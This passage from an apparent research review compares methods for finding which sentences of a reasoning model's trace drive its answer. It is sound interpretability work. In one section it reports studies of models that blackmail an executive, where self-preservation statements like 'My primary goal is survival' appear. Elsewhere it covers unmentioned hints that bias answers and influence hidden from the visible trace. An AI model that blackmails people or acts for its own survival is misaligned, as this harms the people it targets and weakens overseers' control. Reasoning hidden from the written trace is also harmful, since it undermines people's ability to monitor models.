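In the blackmail scenario, all four kinds changed the immediate plan about equally often, so the large difference in outcomes must arise mostly later in the trace. In mathematics, the model ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often, but the resampled sentences had the highest average rating for local effect size, at 3.84 out of 5, compared with 3.49 for the handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. Their warning about handwritten edits therefore applies most strongly to open-ended decisions, and less to the mathematical traces that most other studies of reasoning models use.

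### Content that returns after removal

The content of a replaced sentence may still appear later in the trace. For example, if the new sentence 4 doesn't mention the right angle, sentence 6 may. The answers then barely change, so the original sentence looks unimportant.

Macar and colleagues handle this by removing the content repeatedly. After each resampling, they search the new text for the sentence closest to the original. If it is similar enough, they resample again from that sentence. The number of rounds the content survives is its resilience. They then recalculate importance using only the rollouts in which nothing similar appears at the replaced position or anywhere after it:

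$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i) \,\|\, p(A)\,\big]$$

They applied this to 20 blackmail traces from each of four reasoning models. Ordinary counterfactual importance was fairly even across sentence types, but plans stood out under the new measure. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after one to four rounds and had an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003. Macar and colleagues conclude that these statements are more likely to be rationalizations than causes of the blackmail. They present this as a null finding rather than proof that self-preservation plays no part, because a motive could affect the model without appearing in the text.

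The new measure also has a drawback, because it selects rollouts by what happens after the replacement, and that can depend on the outcome. A rollout in which the model never again plans to threaten the executive will rarely end in blackmail, almost by definition, so plans could receive a high importance even if the original sentence did little to cause the blackmail. In the triangle example, the model may already have been confused in a disproportionate number of the rollouts that never mention a right angle. This objection applies less to the self-preservation result, because even this selection produced almost no change.

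### Influences the trace never mentions

Resampling can also trace the effect of something the reasoning trace doesn't mention. Macar and colleagues gave the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They selected 40 questions for which a wrong hint raised the share of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one trace that ended with the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint.

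They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the trace and let the model continue. By varying how many sentences they kept, they measured how much of the hint's influence was already in the text at each point. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. Across the hinted traces, the model used the word "Wait" 30% less often.

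Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint slightly biases many small decisions. They selected traces that ended with the hinted answer, so the share had to be high by the end, and only the gradual rise is informative. A useful comparison would be traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. If the share also rises gradually in those traces, the pattern may be typical of wrong answers in general.

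A gradual effect like this is a problem for any search for thought anchors. If 40 sentences each shift the answers slightly, each can have negligible importance even though together they decide the outcome.

### Replications in 2026

*Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, a five-day training project by JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz, repeated the analysis on invented criminal cases. A model had to declare the defendant innocent or guilty, and they focused on 18 cases in which its verdict varied from run to run. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, they again found that replacing a few of the sentences changed the verdict far more than replacing others. But these sentences mostly recalled facts of the case rather than planning or expressing doubt.

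They suggest that legal reasoning depends more on bringing facts together than on choosing a method. This is plausible, but fact recall also made up much of the traces from both models they tested. If most sentences are fact recall, most anchors probably will be too. Comparing the average importance of each category, as Bogdan and colleagues did, would avoid this problem.

The attention a sentence received correlated with its importance at 0.23, and recent sentences got most of the attention regardless of importance. JeaniceK and colleagues found receiver heads in the distilled Llama 8B model, mainly in its later layers. Bogdan and colleagues had seen this concentration in later layers in the Qwen model but not in this Llama model.

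They also removed individual sentences and measured the effect on later predictions, much as attention suppression does. Some apparent long-range links joined sentences that shared a phrase, such as "The prosecution says" or "the threshold", so the model may just have been copying the phrase. Removing a fact from the case description mostly affected sentences that restated it. They note that they would have had to remove those restatements too to see whether the model drew any conclusions from the fact.

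*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applies receiver heads to another distilled model, Qwen 7B, and reports that many of the sentences the heads pick out are plans or reflections on the model's own reasoning. This matches the original attention result but doesn't test the resampling result, because receiver heads select sentences by attention, not by their effect on the answer.

### Cheaper estimates

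Running 100 rollouts per sentence takes a lot of compute, so several groups have looked for substitutes. Macar and colleagues pooled similar sentences from many traces in a study of hiring decisions. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a candidate, and the name on each of eight résumés varied by apparent gender and ethnicity. The researchers generated 500 traces for each version and resampled only once from each sentence. They sorted the sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters and calculated how much the share of "yes" decisions changed, on average, after a sentence from each cluster.

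Sentences stating that the question was only whether to interview the candidate formed one of the most favourable clusters for all eight résumés, raising the share of "yes" decisions by 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" has almost no effect, because the earlier text has already settled the decision. A search for correlations would still have ranked it near the top, since it precedes a rejection 99% of the time.

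Many of the other effects are small enough to be doubtful. Sentences that only name the candidate had effects between −2.6 and +1.5 points. Macar and colleagues report that describing a candidate as overqualified tends to encourage rejection, yet "So maybe he's overqualified" raised the share of "yes" decisions by 1.0 to 1.3 points for four of the résumés.

Probes take even less compute, since they need no additional rollouts once trained. JeaniceK and colleagues trained several kinds to predict which verdict the model would give if forced to stop. The best one, which uses attention to combine information from different tokens, predicted that verdict correctly for up to 95% of sentences in new cases. But it was trained on forced answers, so it presumably also misses sentences that matter only because of the reasoning they lead to.

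*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses similar probes to find the point where an answer forms. Stopping the trace there shortened it by up to 55% on average, with little effect on performance. Locating this point could make it unnecessary to resample the end of a trace, where the answer no longer changes, but it would not show which earlier sentences led to the answer.

### What to compare a sentence with

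Any measure of a sentence's effect depends on the alternative. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* uses the advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning. It is the average reward with the step in place minus the average reward when the model continues freely from just before it:

$$\hat A(s_t, a_t) = \hat Q(s_t, a_t) - \hat V(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the text so far, $a_t$ is the step, and $\hat Q$ and $\hat V$ are the two averages. The reward can be 1 for a correct answer, which measures whether the step helps, or 1 for the same answer as in the original trace, which measures whether the step explains what the model did.

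Unlike KL divergence, the advantage is negative for a harmful step. It also doesn't filter replacements by meaning, so it needs no arbitrary similarity threshold. In the earlier example, the model answers correctly in 90% of rollouts with the sentence about the right angle and 74% when it continues freely, so the advantage is 0.16. The difference would be 0.40 if the comparison included only replacements that mean something else. The advantage is smaller because the model would often have noticed the right angle anyway. For the same reason, a step that the model almost always writes will have an advantage near zero, however much the answer depends on it.

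*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) compares continuing from a point in a trace with restarting the problem, using the same total number of tokens. This comparison is stricter because it accounts for the computation that a continuation from late in the trace inherits. Only 1 of 178 comparisons showed a point whose value a fresh start could not reproduce.

This result does not contradict the base-16 case. Sentence 13 clearly changed the course of that trace, and the new comparison tests whether the model could have done as well by abandoning the trace. If it could, sentence 13 explains how that one trace reached 19, but the model did not need it to solve the problem.

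## How the methods compare on the same trace

The other methods would describe sentence 13 of the base-16 trace quite differently from resampling, because each measures something else.

| Method | Unit | Access needed | Quantity measured | Kind of evidence | Main way to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step extraction | Sentence, paragraph or chosen span | Text | The function of each step and its links to earlier steps | A reading of the text | The model may not have used the links an annotator sees |
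| Steering vectors | Token, averaged over labelled passages | Activations, and the ability to change them | How often a behaviour appears when the vector is added or subtracted | Intervention on activations | The vector may cause a behaviour without being what the model normally uses |
| Token-level SAEs | Token | Activations and a trained SAE | The strength of each feature at each token | Correlation, unless steering follows | A feature may respond to wording |
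| Sentence-level SAEs | Sentence or step | Activations (in one version, only text) and a trained SAE | The category or features of each step | Correlation, unless steering follows | Categories may group sentences by form or subject |
| Resampling | Sentence | The ability to continue an unfinished trace | The change in the distribution of final answers | Intervention on the text | A sentence may look unimportant because another route leads to the same answer |

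### Sentence 13 of the base-16 trace

Bogdan and colleagues used their own methods to measure the effect of sentence 13, the proposal to convert the number to decimal. The sentence has high counterfactual importance. It also starts a group of sentences, 13 to 19, that sets up the conversion and appears in the attention patterns of the receiver heads.

With attention suppression, by contrast, none of the links that Bogdan and colleagues single out starts at sentence 13. This makes sense if sentence 13 mattered because it started the conversion. Suppression keeps the rest of the trace as written, so the conversion is still there even when later sentences can't attend to the proposal in sentence 13.

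For the other methods, we are inferring the results from how they work. In step extraction, GPT-4o's instructions allow two labels for sentence 13: plan generation, which covers deciding on a plan, and uncertainty management, which covers proposing alternative plans. Backtracking is the closest of the six behaviours. An annotator would probably also link the sentence to the decision to check in sentence 12. The same labels would fit an alternative plan that did not help.

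A steering vector for backtracking would probably make sentences like this one more common when added and rarer when subtracted. It would also promote unsuccessful alternatives, so we would learn little about this particular sentence.

The sentence opens with "alternatively" and "maybe", two of the ten reasoning words that Galichin and colleagues used to select features from a token-level SAE. If each word and comma is one token, the windows for ReasonScore cover "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate" and leave out the part about decimal. These features would probably be just as active on "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the bits in each digit", which could easily lead back to the wrong answer of 20. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* exposed this weakness by inserting a few words into unrelated text.

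A sentence-level SAE might not do much better. Venhoff and colleagues found a taxonomy for the smallest distilled Qwen model that includes a category for suggesting possibilities, which would group sentence 13 with plain guesses.

Only resampling takes into account what the model does after the sentence. But it can't explain why the model proposed the conversion. A researcher would need the activations for that.

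### The cost of resampling

The traces that Bogdan and colleagues analysed averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. A rollout has to write the rest of the trace, which is about half of it on average, or 2,104 tokens. With 100 rollouts per sentence, one trace requires

$$144 \times 100 \times 2{,}104 \approx 30 \text{ million generated tokens}$$

One set of rollouts per sentence is enough, because the rollouts that start after one sentence are also the ones that start before the next. At this rate, 20 traces need about 600 million tokens.

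Training an SAE takes a lot of compute up front, though the amount is less daunting when compared with resampling. Hu, Ward and colleagues trained their transcoder adapters, which are close relatives of SAEs, on about 380 million tokens, as many as resampling 13 traces would generate. Cheng, Lu and colleagues trained their larger SAE on 108 million tokens, equivalent to fewer than four traces, and Goodfire used 3 billion for Kimi K2 Thinking, equivalent to about 100. Training tokens are also faster to process in one respect, because the model can read existing text in parallel but has to generate new text one token at a time. But training the adapters also requires backward passes through the model.

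Once trained, an SAE can process an average trace in one pass over its 4,208 tokens, about 7,200 times fewer than resampling generates. This pass shows only how strongly each feature activates. To find out what 46 features do, a researcher might generate 100 steered traces for each, which would take another 19 million tokens for a single problem. Most of the SAE's computational advantage over resampling therefore disappears when it is used to study causal effects.

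Resampling only up to the point where the answer settles would save some of the cost. If this happens after a fraction $f$ of the trace, the remaining cost is

$$1 - (1-f)^2$$

of the original. Skipping the second half of a trace saves only a quarter of the tokens, because the longest rollouts start early. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* found that a Gemma 4 model usually settled on its answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. The cost would fall to between 24% and 41% for Gemma, but only to between 68% and 90% for GPT-OSS.

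### Why removing hesitation can leave accuracy unchanged

Sentences that express doubt or propose another approach have high average counterfactual importance. Surprisingly, though, when Hu, Ward and colleagues removed the adapter features behind hesitation, accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks. *Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression* (2025) reports a similar result from suppressing "Wait", "But", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". In the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this shortened responses on AIME 2024 by 28.7% without reducing accuracy.

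The choice of problems explains some of the difference. Bogdan and colleagues used problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. When a model nearly always gets a problem right, its answers barely vary, so no sentence is likely to have much importance. If a fifth of the problems in a benchmark are borderline, and removing hesitation lowers accuracy on those by 10 percentage points, the overall score falls by 2 points, less than one problem in a 30-problem competition. Hu, Ward and colleagues did find a loss on AIME 2025, the hardest of their mathematics benchmarks.

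Because counterfactual importance doesn't distinguish helpful doubts from harmful ones, both kinds can score highly while their effects on average accuracy cancel out. Half of the traces that Bogdan and colleagues analysed end in a wrong answer, so harmful doubts could account for part of the high average score.

Many doubts also come too late to change the answer. Bogdan and colleagues excluded the part of each trace after the answer had settled, whereas removing features affects the whole trace. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* reports frequent hedging after the boundary where the answer settles. In one test with GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, and the forced answer stayed the same in 95% of runs. When they instead cut the trace at the boundary and changed 20% of the numbers in the remaining text, the answer stayed the same in 61%. The comparison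 is uneven because the model could still read the intact earlier reasoning in the first condition. The hedging result is also partly true by definition, since a doubt that changes the final answer would normally come before that answer settles.

A model can also change its plan without using a word of hesitation. When Wang, Feng and colleagues banned "wait" and 16 other words, Qwen3-32B still identified and discarded an extraneous root in one published example. The ban sometimes hurt performance. Kimi-VL, a model that reasons about images, lost 7.25 points on the EMMA-mini benchmark while its responses became 60% shorter.

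*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) distinguishes reflections that merely confirm earlier work from other reflections. The words that open these confirmations tend to have lower probabilities, so the method bans "wait" only where the model gives it a low probability. This shortened responses while maintaining performance, which suggests that much of a model's unnecessary hesitation is confirmation, although the paper acknowledges that the rule may also remove other reflections.

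Finally, the model may recover later from a missing doubt. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, deleted single steps from traces, replaced them with filler or paraphrased them. This rarely had a meaningful effect on whether the model could give the correct answer, which they attribute to redundancy. But they left the later steps in place, which may have repeated or built on what was missing.

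Recovery alone can't resolve the tension, because a rollout can also recover after resampling replaces a sentence. Recovery would have to be easier when hesitation features are missing than when a sentence is replaced, perhaps because the model makes the same change of plan in plainer words.

An experiment could separate these explanations by sampling many continuations from points where the model often expresses doubt. The researcher would sort the next sentences by whether they contain a hesitation word and whether they change the plan. Invented examples for the base-16 problem might look like this:

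| | Same plan | New plan |
|---|---|---|
| No hesitation word | "Each digit takes four bits, so the total is 20." | "I'll convert the number to decimal." |
| Hesitation word | "Wait, each digit takes four bits, so the total is 20." | "Alternatively, maybe I can convert it to decimal." |

The model would then finish the trace many times from each version. If accuracy differed between the columns but not the rows, the change of plan would affect accuracy but the word would not. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten insertions often had little effect, a problem that using the model's own sentences would avoid.

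To test whether the model recovers from a missing doubt, the researcher could suppress the hesitation features for one sentence in some runs and for the rest of the trace in others. If accuracy fell only with the longer suppression, later doubts were probably making up for the missing one. Including easy problems would show how much the results depend on choosing borderline ones, and measuring accuracy as well as KL divergence would separate helpful doubts from harmful ones.

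*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) already uses part of this design. It adds a short cue to an unfinished trace, samples several continuations with and without the cue, and compares the answers. Both versions start from the same text, so differences between whole traces don't affect the comparison. But with 100 continuations per version and accuracy near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. A real effect of 10 points would be hard to detect at a single place in a trace, so researchers would have to combine results from many places.

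### Studies that combine the methods

No published study seems to have tested whether SAE features or probes predict counterfactual importance as measured by resampling. *Thought Anchors* comes closest, reporting weak correlations of around 0.2 between resampling and its attention measures.

Nikankin and colleagues come closest with probes, but they define importance differently. They shorten a trace, force the model to answer, and look for a small set of steps that still gives the correct answer in at least four of five attempts. The model must also still assign the shortened trace a fairly high probability. They label the steps in the final set important and the steps they discarded early, because those seem to have little influence on the answer, removable. They leave the rest unlabeled.

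Under this definition, sentence 13 of the base-16 trace would probably be removable, because the conversion itself is enough to reach 19 without the sentence proposing it. A probe could therefore predict removability perfectly and still miss the sentence with the highest counterfactual importance.

The probes take a step's activations, averaged over its tokens, and predict whether the step is important. On HARP, a collection of competition problems, their accuracy was 80.0% to 82.5% across five reasoning models, compared with 50% for guessing. When the models processed each step without the preceding text, the probes' accuracy fell to 56.7% to 72.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which classified the steps from the text without training on the labels, reached at most about 60%.

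Nikankin and colleagues found that a probe for importance worked about as well when it used the activations of a different model that had only read the trace. That model had only the text, so the text must contain the signal, even if Gemini failed to find it without training. This counts against their conclusion that activations contain information about importance that the text does not reveal.

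The accuracy may also be somewhat too high. The researchers split individual steps between training and testing, so steps from the same trace could appear in both, and they reported the best test result from any point in training. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) keeps all data from one question on the same side of the split, because activations from the same trace are strongly correlated. It copies an activation from a chain of thought into a run where the model answers directly, which recovers the answer in 17% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and 28% for Qwen 2.5 7B. It also trains probes to predict which copies will succeed. Copying directly tests what an activation can do, but not how a sentence affects the rest of a trace.

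The missing study would be fairly easy to start. The 20 traces from *Thought Anchors* contain almost 2,900 sentences, most of which have an importance score. A researcher could train a probe or a set of SAE features to predict the scores on some problems, test it on others, and compare its predictions with those from a sentence's position and category. But the traces cover only ten problems, which is too few for a reliable result, and adding more would take most of the compute, at 30 million tokens per trace.

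### How much has to pass through the visible trace

All these methods assume to some extent that the written trace carries the model's reasoning. Step extraction also relies on words having their ordinary meanings. Steering vectors and SAEs use activations, but researchers usually choose or name the directions from the text, so misleading text can still mislead the researchers. Resampling depends less on meaning, because a sentence in a private code could still have high importance if replacing it changed the answer. However, an embedding model might not recognise which replacements meant the same thing.

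Resampling needs the model's reasoning to depend on particular sentences that can be replaced. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) studied a case where much of the influence does not pass through such sentences. They gave two models descriptions of ethical conflicts, with or without a suggestion from the user that the person who wrote the description was in the wrong. Measured against the judgements of an online community, accuracy fell with the suggestion from 72.3% to 62.5% for a distilled DeepSeek model and from 76.2% to 72.6% for a Gemma 4 model. A search of 500 responses per model found 113 from the DeepSeek model and 4 from the Gemma model that explicitly acknowledged the suggestion.

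Im and colleagues kept each response fixed and compared the model's next-token predictions under the two prompts to locate the influence. They then trained a small network to edit the activations at a middle layer so that the model's predictions would match those under the other prompt. For the DeepSeek model, the edits removed 47.8% of the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions. Training the network to match the activations instead of the predictions removed only 20.4%. This is a concern for ordinary SAEs, which learn to reconstruct activations, because a closer match to the activations does not necessarily preserve more of the model's behaviour.

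The most influential edits were often at spaces, line breaks, punctuation and the words of the question. In Gemma, 29.5% of indentation tokens were among the top 5% of tokens by influence, about six times the rate expected by chance. To check this, Im and colleagues copied the model's activations between the two prompts at the question and at such filler tokens, and its predictions moved towards those for the other prompt. Line breaks and indents may matter partly because they come just before the model generates the start of the next point. The experiment covers only two fairly small models and one kind of suggestion.

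An annotator would not label an indent, and a resampled trace would contain new indents that could carry the same influence from the prompt. Replacing sentences one at a time might then show that none of them mattered much, even though the suggestion in the prompt had changed the answer. A researcher would have to change the prompt to find the effect.
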